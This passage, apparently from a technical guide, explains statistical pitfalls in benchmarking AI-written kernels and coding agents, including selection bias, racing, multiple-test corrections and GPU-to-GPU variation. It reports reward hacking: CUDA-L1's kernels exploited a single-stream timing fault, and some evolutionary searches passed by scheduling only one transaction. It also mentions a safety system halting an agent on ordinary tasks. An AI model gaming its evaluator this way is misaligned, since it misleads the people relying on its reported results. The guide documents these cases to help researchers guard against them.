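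Re-measuring also doesn't make the search's log accurate. A candidate that is only as fast as the current program appears faster in half the comparisons, by an average of 0.8 percent. A developer who multiplied the gains from 20 such replacements would report a speedup of about 1.17 for a program that had not improved. Hu and Tang point out that if all candidates are slightly harmful, true performance falls with every replacement while the log shows only gains. Timing the final program directly against the original baseline avoids this error.

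Researchers disagree about which of the two methods finds better programs. Li simulated both, along with a search that draws independent candidates and keeps the best. The measurement noise was as large as the natural spread in program quality. The table gives the true quality of each search's result in standard deviations of that spread.

| Measurements | Independent candidates | Stored score | Re-measured score |
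|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.45 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 512 | 2.16 | 2.03 | 1.17 |
| 8,192 | 2.69 | 3.52 | 1.14 |

The search with stored scores kept improving, while the one that re-measured stopped improving because it kept accepting worse programs. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) reached a similar conclusion mathematically. If a stored score is too high, a program whose true score is that high is often only a few changes away. Re-measuring adds the risk that the search discards a good program after one low reading.

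This advantage may not carry over to AI-written programs. When Li ran a search with a language model, using stored scores gave no advantage within 400 measurements. Even where stored scores led to better programs, they were poor estimates of quality. In the simulation, the stored score exceeded the true quality by 1.98 standard deviations after 32 measurements and by 3.62 after 8,192. A search can reasonably use stored scores to decide what to try next, but a developer shouldn't report them as results.

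### Measuring the winner again

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner, then measure it again. The errors in the new measurements had no influence on the choice, so they are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Detecting a one-percent gain at a CV of 0.7 percent takes seven or eight pairs of measurements, which is little extra work after trying 300 candidates.

After retesting the winning candidate, the developer has to report only the new result. If a candidate with no real gain measured 1.8 percent faster in the search and 0 percent faster in the retest, averaging the two would still give a false gain of 0.9 percent. Selection bias also returns if the winner fails and the developer retests the runner-up, then the third candidate, and so on, and reports the first success. If the score depends on the test instances, the developer also has to use new instances in the retest.

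*Feedback Over Form* (2026) searched for good combinations of small code-writing models, scoring each combination once. Average scores from five runs were 5 to 7 percent lower. The combination with the best average didn't come from the search run with the highest original score, so choosing by that score would have picked the wrong one.

Retesting on new questions removes the bias, but the result can still be imprecise. In Hu and Tang's study, testing the original and final instructions on 64 new questions each took a tenth of the resources used for the search. This reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points, but an error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain.

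Retesting the apparent winner also can't recover a good candidate the search overlooked. Suppose one of a hundred candidates is truly 1 percent faster, the others have no gain, and each measured gain has an error of 1 percent. After one measurement each, the faster candidate ranks first only about one time in twelve. The new test will usually show that the apparent winner has no gain, but the developer still won't know which candidate is faster.

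### Racing

Racing improves the choice by measuring promising candidates more often. The developer measures every candidate a few times, drops those that are behind, and uses the remaining measurements on the rest. For example, a developer could measure a hundred candidates twice, the best 25 six more times, and the best five another 20 times. That takes 450 measurements, whereas measuring all hundred candidates 28 times, as often as the finalists, would take 2,800.

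This approach risks dropping a good candidate early. In this example, the candidate with a true one-percent gain has about a 23 percent chance of missing the first cut. If it reaches the final, its average has a standard error of about 0.2 percent, so it should be easy to recognize.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system that searches for better reinforcement-learning algorithms, evaluates candidates in three stages. Each new algorithm first trains for 50,000 steps with one seed. Promising ones train for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best of those train for a million steps with three. A single evaluation in the last stage takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours, so running it on every candidate would take a lot of compute. But short training runs can favor algorithms that learn quickly at first over ones that eventually do better, and adding seeds doesn't correct that.

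Racing reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it, because the best finalist's score is still partly due to luck. The developer needs one more independent measurement of that finalist to report the gain.

### Correcting for many tests

A developer may test every candidate for significance instead of choosing one. If a hundred candidates have no gain and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent level is 99.4 percent.

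The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For a hundred tests, each candidate needs a p-value below 0.0005, which raises the one-sided threshold from 1.64 to 3.29 standard errors. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5 percent, even if the tests share a baseline. The number of tests has to include candidates that the developer tried and abandoned.

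Under the stricter threshold, a true gain must be about 4.13 standard errors, instead of 2.49, to be detected 80 percent of the time, so detecting a gain of the same size takes 2.75 times as many pairs. At a CV of 0.7 percent, detecting a one-percent gain takes at least 17 pairs per candidate, or 1,700 for a hundred candidates. Racing followed by a new test of the winner usually takes fewer measurements. A developer who wants to keep many improvements can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false gains among the accepted candidates.

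A candidate that passes the Bonferroni threshold can still have a measured gain well above its true gain, because favorable measurement errors make passing more likely.

### The Ladder rule

Public leaderboards have an additional problem because entrants use their scores to prepare the next submission. On Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, entrants predict hidden labels, such as whether people will like a photo. The public leaderboard scores submissions on part of the test data, and the rest determines the final ranking.

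Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a competition entrant could get a high public score without learning anything about the task. When the answers are yes or no, the entrant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that get more than half right, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list scores well on the public data because each kept list was slightly lucky there, but it does no better than guessing on the remaining data.

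The Ladder rule gives entrants less information to exploit. The leaderboard posts a new submission's error rate only if it is lower than the best rate posted so far, R, by more than a fixed margin η, and it rounds the new rate to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows R again, and the entrant learns only that the submission didn't improve on R by more than η.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with n test items and k submissions, a suitable η keeps the leaderboard's error to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability. Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √(k/n). The number of submissions therefore affects the error much less under the Ladder rule, but because of the cube root, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many test items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items must also grow in proportion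 to the number of accounts an entrant controls.

Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also propose a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each test item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error. This corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, and they describe the test as a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the automatic version changed the ranking very little. Most differences among the leaders were too small to matter, and after a Bonferroni correction, only the eighth and ninth of the top ten differed significantly from the first.

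A record table for kernels could use the same rule, with a margin based on timing noise, but it would exclude real gains smaller than the margin. An entrant can keep such a gain and submit again after finding another, since the combined improvement may exceed the margin. An automated search that discards every candidate below the margin loses these gains permanently.

### CUDA-L1's safeguards

When a system learns from measured speedups, timing noise also affects its training. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels for KernelBench, using the measured speedup as the reward. If noise makes a slow kernel look fast, training makes the model more likely to write similar kernels.

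They therefore ran each evaluation for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU, timing the candidate and the reference in random order. This produced from tens of thousands to a million pairs of timings, depending on the kernel. The system divided the speedups into seven groups, averaged each group and used the median of the seven averages. It discarded the evaluation if the variance between groups exceeded 0.005, and it rounded speedups toward 1, so that 1.118 became 1.11.

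The system treated a speedup above 3x, or more than twice the previous best, as suspicious and repeated the measurement on a second GPU of the same type. It accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10 percent.

None of this corrected a timing error that affected every repetition. The evaluator timed only one of the GPU's streams (see the section on systematic errors), and 82 of the 250 kernels exploited this by running work on other streams. The paper's abstract still gives an average speedup of 17.7. After fixing the fault, Li and colleagues report an average of 3.12 and a median of 1.42 against PyTorch's default mode. The largest speedup fell from 449 to 120.

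An outside tester criticized *CUDA-L1*'s weak baselines as well as its timing in a discussion on Hugging Face. Some kernels gained speed by turning on PyTorch features that the baseline could also have used. The tester re-timed five randomly chosen problems without these advantages and found speedups below 1.5. Five problems are too few to estimate the average, but the result is compatible with the corrected median. The CUDA-L1 team replied that they had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines.

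In the corrected results, three quarters of the kernels still have a speedup of at least 1.17, which is much more than the noise in most careful measurements. The gains are uncertain for the roughly 40 kernels with speedups between 1.01 (the team's threshold for a meaningful speedup) and 1.17.

The safeguards are too loose at the lower end of that range. A variance of 0.005 is a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the seven group averages vary that much and are independent, their median has a standard error of about 3 points, so the error in an accepted evaluation could be several times the size of a one-percent gain. Many evaluations probably varied less, but the cutoff doesn't guarantee that they did.

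The published scores are also averages of the speedups in individual pairs, and this averaging inflates the score of a noisy candidate. If the candidate's runtime varies independently of the reference's, with a coefficient of variation of 10 percent, an unchanged kernel shows an average speedup of about 1.01, no matter how many pairs the evaluator measures.

The second GPU can't confirm a one-percent gain either. The system uses it only for large or sudden speedups, so a kernel at 1.01 normally wouldn't be measured again. Even if it were, a result of 0.92 on the second GPU would be within 10 percent of 1.01, so the system would accept the gain despite measuring a slowdown. The rule works for a speedup of 3.3, since agreement within 10 percent means the second GPU measured at least 2.97. To support a one-percent gain, the second measurement would have to show that gain on its own, with a standard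 error of about 0.4 percent or less.

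## Comparing the agents and search methods that write the programs

A careful retest can show that one program is 1% faster than another, but it can't show that the agent that wrote the faster program is better, because each agent would write a different program if run again.

Suppose two agents are equally good, and the speedups of the programs they write for a task vary from one search to the next with a standard deviation of 5 percent. A researcher runs each agent once and times the two programs until each speedup has a standard error of 0.1 percent. A significance test on these timings will find a difference about 97 percent of the time. The programs do differ, but only because one search was luckier. If one agent were 2 percent better on average, the researcher would need about 78 searches per agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, according to the sample-size formula in the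 section on statistical tests.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about small p-values. A test can correctly describe the difference between two runs without establishing that the methods differ, because two runs are too few to show how much each method's results vary.

### Three layers of variation

An agent's benchmark score can change for three reasons. Timing the same program again gives a slightly different result, repeating the search produces another program, and a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder for the agent.

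With T tasks, R independent searches per task and M measurements of each finished program, the variance of the average score is

σ_T²/T + σ_S²/(T × R) + σ_M²/(T × R × M)

where σ_T is the standard deviation between tasks, σ_S the one between searches on the same task, and σ_M the one between measurements of the same program. Measuring each program a hundred times makes the measurement term negligible and leaves the other two as they were. The task term disappears if the researcher cares only about these particular tasks.

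Spreading a fixed number of searches over as many tasks as possible is most efficient, as with seeds and instances. But a benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so in practice researchers can only add searches per task. How much this helps depends on how much noise comes from the searches compared with the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on question-and-answer and programming benchmarks. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels. Randomness in the individual answers is then usually a larger source of noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers makes the comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result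 if the researcher uses one answer per problem and ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

### The ranking on Accelerate Bench

Liu and colleagues measured variation at all three layers on Accelerate Bench, the set of 32 scientific programs from earlier sections. Each agent is a language model together with its harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. The agent has eight hours per task, during which it can call a public test that rebuilds its program and typically runs it on two inputs. A separate evaluator then scores the final program on typically four inputs, some of them larger or newly drawn. An agent's score is the average share of the baseline's runtime that its programs save, with incorrect programs counted as zero.

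The table shows the results for version 1.1, with one run per agent and task. The geometric mean counts incorrect and slower programs as a speedup of 1.

| Agent | Score | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40 |
| Hy4-Preview | 45.2% | 2.31 |
| Hy4 | 45.0% | 2.41 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 |
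| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.1% | 2.28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 39.7% | 2.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39.3% | 2.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.9% | 2.19 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% | 1.92 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.0% | 1.98 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 2.13 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.76 |

Part of the ranking depends on rules unrelated to noise. The provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three tasks, which Liu and colleagues count as zeros. With Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on those tasks, Opus would score 65.2 percent, and Sonnet's lead would shrink from 8.0 points to 2.2. The three GPT models ran in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and all the others in Anthropic's, Claude Code, so the table can't separate the effects of the models from those of their harnesses. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes the Hy models.

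#### Re-judging the finished programs

Liu and colleagues judged 173 finished programs twice more (see the section on speedup thresholds), and the results also show how noisy the evaluation is. The programs came from three runs each of GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score when re-judged | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation of the score between three runs | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |
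| Median CV of a program's speedup | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Programs whose correctness verdict changed | 3 of 96 | 7 of 77 |

A CV of 3 percent is too small to explain a standard deviation of 1.45 points. For a program that runs twice as fast as the baseline, a 3 percent error changes the reward by about 1.5 points. If all 32 programs had independent errors of that size, the score would vary by only about 0.3 points. Most of the variation must therefore come from a minority of programs with much noisier timings or changing verdicts. Noisy timings alone can produce this much variation. On the machine used for the ranking, they gave GPT-6 Astra's first two runs standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.6 points. Extra measurements would therefore reduce the noise in the score more if they went to the noisiest programs than if they were spread evenly across all programs.

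#### Separating timing from search

Independent runs differ both because the agent writes different programs and because the evaluator measures them with error. For GPT-6 Astra, noise from re-judging accounts for about a third (1.45²/2.48²) of the variance between runs, which would leave about two thirds for the search.

This split is very imprecise. Liu and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 0.07 to 3.30 for the ratio. The ratio of the true variances can't exceed 1, since every run includes measurement error. The data are therefore compatible with measurement error causing anything from a small part of the variation to all of it. The imprecision is mainly because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 2.48 points from three runs is compatible with a true value between 1.3 and 15.6. Estimating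 it to within about 10 percent would take around 50 runs.

For the same reason, the measured values of 2.48 and 4.42 points don't show that Hy4-Preview is less consistent than GPT-6 Astra. In an earlier version of the benchmark, eight agents ran each task three times, and the standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The ranking still changed little. Hy4-Preview came first and Hy3 last in every round, and only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed places between any two rounds. The agents in those pairs had similar average scores.

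#### Resampling the tasks

Liu and colleagues also used bootstrapping to estimate how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks. They resampled the 32 tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the differences between the agents each time. For 64 of the 120 pairs of agents, the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero. If all the agents were equally good, about six of the intervals would exclude zero by chance.

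Claude Sonnet 5.5 is clearly ahead of every agent that doesn't use a Claude model, and the interval for each of these leads starts at 13.4 points or higher. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.2 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 18.2. Below these two, no agent is distinguishable from the next one in the table.

Liu and colleagues write that these intervals cover only the variation between tasks, and that repeated runs and repeated judging would add more. This seems to count some of the noise twice. The agent searches separately on each task, so a lucky search or timing on one task also increases the spread between tasks, which the bootstrap already includes. Wang likewise treats the spread across questions, with one answer per question, as the total noise from differences between questions and randomness in the answers. The intervals do omit luck that all 32 tasks share, such as the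 provider serving a weaker version of the model during the run.

When a single search writes one heuristic and the researcher tests it on a thousand instances, all thousand scores depend on that search. Resampling the instances therefore cannot show how much the scores would have differed with another search.

#### What a two-point lead would require

GPT-6 Astra scored 2.0 points more than Hy4-Preview. If the measured standard deviations are right, the difference between single runs of these two agents has a standard deviation of √(2.48² + 4.42²), or 5.1 points. Detecting a true two-point difference on these 32 tasks would take about 40 runs of each agent. At the maximum of eight hours per task, that is about 10,000 hours for each agent.

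Single runs vary by similar amounts on other benchmarks. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The share of issues solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model pick its most likely output. They warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Wang's rule of thumb supports this. In single runs, the standard error of the difference between two similar agents is roughly equal to that of one agent's share of solved tasks, which is about 2 points at 70 percent on 500 tasks.

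### Rankings that change with the search budget

As with randomized heuristics, which search method wins can depend on whether the user runs each method once or keeps the best of many runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested how much this choice affects the ranking.

Oved and colleagues compared OpenEvolve with EvoX, which also changes its own rule for selecting programs as it runs, and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search in other ways. All three used the same language model, GPT-5 mini. Each method ran 40 independent searches on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per search and one program proposed per iteration. The researchers used these records to calculate the expected best score for any number of searches up to 40 and any length up to 200 iterations.

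In PRISM, a program schedules requests to language models on a set of servers. The Cloudcast task is to send data to several places at low cost, and the transaction scheduling task is to order database operations. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The fifth task is circle packing. Higher scores are better, and the table multiplies the Cloudcast scores by 1,000 and the Heilbronn scores by 100.

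| Task | EvoX, 1 search | EvoX, best of 40 | OpenEvolve, 1 search | OpenEvolve, best of 40 | AdaEvolve, 1 search | AdaEvolve, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26.254 | 26.256 | 26.240 | 26.256 | 26.285 | 26.788 |
| Cloudcast | 1.19 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Transactions | 4,255 | 4,386 | 4,229 | 4,973 | 4,766 | 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 | 2.6360 | 2.5472 | 2.6234 | 2.6137 | 2.6358 |
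| Heilbronn | 2.955 | 3.523 | 2.931 | 3.388 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last when each method runs one search and first when each runs forty. Its results vary more than AdaEvolve's, so keeping the best of forty raises its score by 53 percent, compared with 6 percent for AdaEvolve. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve leads with one search and EvoX leads with forty. On both problems, each ranking is correct for the number of searches it is based on.

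The best way to divide a fixed budget also varies between search methods. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four searches of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 searches of 22. But EvoX's expected score on this task rises only from 26.254 with one search to 26.256 with forty, so its exact split hardly matters.

Oved and colleagues also estimated how often a smaller budget would give a different ranking from the full one. This probability falls to zero at the full budget by construction, so it doesn't show that the full ranking is correct, and another forty searches might produce a different winner. On PRISM, AdaEvolve's average search scored only 0.03 more than EvoX's, so its lead of 0.53 after forty searches probably depends on a few lucky searches.

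More searches also give a method more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator. In transaction scheduling, each test contains 100 transactions, but the evaluator didn't check that a program scheduled them all. AdaEvolve's top-scoring program scheduled only one. Two of its forty searches exploited this flaw, which was enough to raise its best-of-forty score to more than four times that of OpenEvolve or EvoX. OpenEvolve's top-scoring program left out about 45 transactions in one of three tests, and only EvoX's scheduled every transaction.

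### Equal proposals and equal computation

Comparing methods at the same number of proposals can also favor one of them, because some methods use more tokens per proposal. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), by the same researchers, counted the tokens used in the 600 recorded searches. An average proposal used 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. On one task, the highest token total among the methods was 1.9 times the lowest for the same number of proposals.

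The difference is larger in comparison with independent sampling, which asks the model for a new program each time without showing it any earlier ones. An evolutionary search includes earlier programs in its prompts, which grow as the search proceeds, so one proposal costs about six times as much as one independent sample.

Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens and removed the programs that exploited the evaluators. Evolution's advantage over independent sampling was then at most 5 percent in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, showed advantages of 23 to 28 percent. On Cloudcast, OpenEvolve led sampling by two percent with equal numbers of proposals but trailed by one percent with equal numbers of tokens, a deficit too small to distinguish from a tie. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's lead over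 sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02, slightly less than EvoX's 1.04.

These margins may understate the value of evolution. The researchers had only 8,000 independent samples per task, so they could compare the methods over only about the first fifth of the recorded evolutionary searches. At that point, evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly stopped improving. When the researchers repeated some of the tests with two other language models, the size of evolution's advantage depended on the model.

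*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares seven search configurations for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. The researchers planned in advance to run ten searches with each configuration, and every search had 64 proposals and used the same model, evaluator and rule for choosing the final program. The evolutionary versions kept improving with more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. Ten searches per configuration give some idea of how much the results depend on luck, but the configurations may have used different amounts of computation for the same number of proposals.

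### Repeating a search with the same settings

Searches can give very different results even when the score has no measurement noise. Hoppe, Röhrig-Zöllner and Knechtges (2026), in *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs*, used OpenEvolve to improve a heuristic that chooses the order in which a computer combines the multidimensional arrays in a tensor network. The order greatly affects the number of arithmetic operations. This number can be calculated exactly from the order, so scoring a heuristic doesn't require timing anything.

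In one initial search with each of many language models, only the small model GPT-OSS-20B, at its highest reasoning setting, beat the baseline, a standard heuristic from the software library cotengra. Its heuristic reduced the number of operations by about 13 percent on average. When the search was repeated 20 times at each of the model's three reasoning settings, the improvement reappeared only "in some cases". Higher reasoning settings tended to give better results, and the scores seemed to cluster more closely as the searches ran longer.

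The first experiment is therefore weak evidence about which model is best. GPT-OSS-20B also beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B, but each model had only one search, so luck could explain the difference. Hoppe and colleagues describe individual searches as highly random and say that patterns emerge only across many of them.

They also report an average gain of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.09, on a logarithmic scale where 0.05 means about 11 percent fewer operations. The 0.09 appears to be the spread between test networks, not between searches. If so, the heuristic helps on some networks and does harm on others, but the 0.09 does not indicate what a second search would produce.

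### Fixed seeds and changing answers

Fixing the random seed doesn't make a search repeatable if it relies on a language model that runs on a provider's servers, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured run-to-run variation on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of 120 visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash writes programs to solve the puzzles, and an evolutionary search improves them, sometimes using the model to make further changes. Across eight runs of the search with the same seed and starting programs, the number of puzzles solved, including partial credit, ranged from 63.3 to 68.3, with a standard deviation of 1.86. Scores differed between runs on 23 of the 120 puzzles.

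Repeating only part of the process hardly reduced this variation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute most of it to an offset (standard deviation 1.63 puzzles) that all repetitions within a run share. Averaging three repetitions therefore lowers the standard error only from 1.86 to 1.71 puzzles.

Fixing the starting programs can hide even more variation. One version of the search worked only with two starting programs and never called the model again. The standard deviation was 0.19 puzzles across four repetitions from the same two programs, but 2.24 across three new sets of starting programs. A researcher who repeated the search only from the same two programs would have reported an error bar about twelve times too small.

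Shared starting programs are still useful for comparing methods if researchers draw several sets. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues gave the same three sets to the cheap evolutionary search and to a method that submits the two starting programs unchanged. The search solved 10.0, 6.5 and 11.2 more puzzles than the other method, an average gain of 9.2 with a standard error of 1.4.

A provider may also update a hosted model or its servers without changing the model's name (Ortin, 2026, *SafeLLM4SE*). If a researcher tests one agent in spring and another in autumn, such an update can look like a difference between the agents. Alternating the agents' runs over the same days protects against this, just as alternating the timings of two programs protects against drift.

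### When one run is enough

One search is enough when only the resulting program matters. A company that wants a faster kernel can run an agent once, time the kernel carefully, and use it if it is faster. The kernel's speed doesn't depend on how often the agent would succeed again. Wang makes a similar exception for important open problems, where the aim is to solve a specific problem rather than estimate a general ability. If the company also wants to know what the next kernel will cost, it needs more than one search.

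A single run can also reveal a very large difference between agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 41.9 points more than Hy3 on Accelerate Bench. Even if both agents' scores have a standard deviation between runs of 4.4 points, the larger of the two measured values, the gap is almost seven standard deviations of the difference.

For smaller differences, Ortin suggests deciding the number of runs as the results come in. The researcher starts with a minimum number, calculates a confidence interval, and adds runs until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Stopping at a chosen width is safer than stopping at the first significant result, because it doesn't favor either agent. But if the first three or four runs happen to agree closely, the interval will look narrow too soon, so the minimum should be more than four.

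## Gains that depend on hardware, drivers, build settings and inputs

Careful timing shows how fast a kernel is on the test machine. Even a real gain that repeats every time there may disappear on another GPU, after a library update or on larger inputs.

### Differences between GPU models

Whether an optimization helps depends on what limits the program's speed. Suppose a kernel needs 100 microseconds to move its data and 60 to do its arithmetic. If the GPU does both at the same time, the kernel takes 100 microseconds. A candidate that recalculates some values instead of reading them from memory needs 98 microseconds for data and 75 for arithmetic, so its speedup is 100/98, or 1.02. On a GPU with the same arithmetic speed but twice the memory bandwidth, the baseline needs 50 and 60 microseconds, and the candidate needs 49 and 75. Arithmetic now limits the speed, so the candidate is slower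 than the baseline, with a speedup of 60/75, or 0.80.

The size of a gain can also depend on the GPU's cache. If an intermediate result fits in one GPU's cache but not in another's, a candidate that avoids storing it saves more time on the second GPU. The number of processing units also matters. A kernel that divides its work into 132 equal tiles can finish in one round on a GPU with 132 units, but on a GPU with 108 it needs a second round, in which most units are idle.

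Some kernels run efficiently on only one generation of chips. Ouyang and colleagues note that FlashAttention-2, a fast attention kernel, loses 47 percent in hardware utilization when moved from NVIDIA's A100 to the newer H100. It may still run faster on the H100, a more powerful chip, but it uses a smaller share of the chip's capacity. Its successor for the H100, FlashAttention-3, is an entirely different algorithm.

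*Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) gives three reasons why an optimization for NVIDIA GPUs may not help on Apple's. The chip may lack an instruction that the optimization needs, such as one that copies data in the background. Apple's software may already have removed the overhead that the optimization saves. Or the optimization may not apply to the workload, as when it sorts a batch of tokens but the batch contains only one. A library update can also end a gain on the original machine by removing the overhead that the optimization saved.

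The simulation study by Nava Garcia and Reguly measured how much the benefit of tuning thread-block shapes varies between GPUs. A GPU runs its threads in blocks, and their system looks for the fastest block shape for each kernel. It tuned every program separately on each GPU and compared the runtime with that of the default shape.

| GPU | Median speedup | Cases that became slower |
|---|---|---|
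| NVIDIA A100 | 1.024 | 11 of 205 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.036 | 4 of 205 |
| AMD MI250 | 1.124 | 1 of 200 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 1.178 | 41 of 180 |
| AMD MI300A | 1.183 | 15 of 205 |

A developer with only an A100 would describe this tuning as a 2 percent gain, but it typically gives 18 percent on an MI300A. These medians also combine programs with very different results. With 27 million grid cells, tuning a seismic simulation gave a median speedup of 1.000 on the H100 and 1.793 on the V100. The order was reversed for a fluid simulation, with 1.069 on the H100 and 0.942 on the V100.

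Some of the slowdowns may come from selection bias, because the system times each block shape only once before choosing the fastest. Nava Garcia and Reguly plan to measure the chosen shapes several times.

### KernelBench on different GPUs

Ouyang and colleagues also timed the kernels from their KernelBench experiments on several GPUs. On Level 1, which consists of single operations, kernels that beat PyTorch on an NVIDIA L40S had similar speedups on the other GPUs. On Level 2, which consists of short sequences of operations, DeepSeek R1's kernels beat PyTorch on 36 percent of tasks on the L40S and 47 percent on an A10G.

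The Level 2 difference is eleven tasks out of a hundred, but the kernels' speedups may have changed less than this suggests. For most models, the median speedup of correct Level 2 kernels was close to 1, and a shift of a few percent can move many such kernels across the fast_1 threshold. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The cause may be that fusing operations reduces memory traffic, which matters more on the A10G because its memory is slower and its cache smaller.

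Zhang and colleagues ran KernelBench-Verified, the 2026 revision, only on an H200, with newer models and a faster baseline. A comparison with the original scores would mix the effects of all three changes, so it wouldn't show how much the GPU matters.

### Differences between GPUs of the same model

Two GPUs of the same model can also run at different speeds. According to *ClusterBench* (2026), small manufacturing differences affect how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. A GPU lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit, so a chip that leaks more current may run more slowly.

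In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) measured these differences in five large computing clusters, each with hundreds or thousands of identical GPUs. They tested more than 90 percent of the GPUs in each cluster and collected over 18,800 hours of data. They calculated variation as four times the interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles) divided by the median, which covers almost all ordinary GPUs and excludes extreme ones.

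The average variation was 8 percent, but it depended strongly on the program. It was 1 percent for PageRank, which mostly waits for memory, 7 to 9 percent for matrix multiplication, and 22 percent for training the image classifier ResNet-50. In the matrix multiplication test, the slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

For normally distributed runtimes, a variation of 8 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent. If a developer times a baseline on one randomly chosen GPU and an equally fast candidate on another, the difference in runtime has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percent. The candidate will therefore appear at least two percent faster about one time in six.

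Repeating the measurements on the same two GPUs won't correct this error, because the differences persist. Sinha and colleagues got consistent results on different days and at different times of day. *PAL* (2024), a study of how to assign jobs to GPUs, notes that slow GPUs stay slow. In *GEM* (2026), the fastest and slowest GPUs were the same at every batch size.

More recent chips also vary. *GEM* found a spread of 1.44 percent among Amazon Trainium chips and 15.86 percent among NVIDIA L40s, with AMD's MI300X in between. *PRISM* (2025) tested matrix multiplication on four generations of NVIDIA GPUs, up to the H200, and found differences of 1.64 to 14.04 percent between GPUs, compared with 0.98 to 6.46 percent across a thousand repetitions on one GPU. These studies may define variation differently from Sinha and colleagues, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the 8 percent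 above.

Users of shared clusters often can't choose their GPUs. According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), users who requested four GPUs in the clusters that Sinha and colleagues studied got a slower one between 22 and 50 percent of the time. A slow GPU can delay a program that has to wait for all four.

In programs that run on many machines, other delays may matter more than slow GPUs. Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2025), in *Unmasking Performance Variability in GPU Codes on Supercomputers*, found that the number of slow GPUs assigned to a job had no effect on its performance on two supercomputers. Runtimes instead changed with how many machines certain other users had at the time. But when a kernel runs on a single GPU, that GPU's speed directly affects the measurement.

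Timing both programs on the same GPU largely cancels the effect of its general speed on the ratio. The ratio can still differ between GPUs when the candidate does more arithmetic than the baseline, because a slower clock then slows the candidate more. A warm room can have the same effect.

To claim a gain for a GPU model in general, a developer has to repeat the comparison on several units and treat each unit as one measurement. If the speedups on five units average 1.020 with a standard deviation of 0.010, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from about 1.008 to 1.032, however many timings the developer takes on each unit.

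### Software versions and baseline settings

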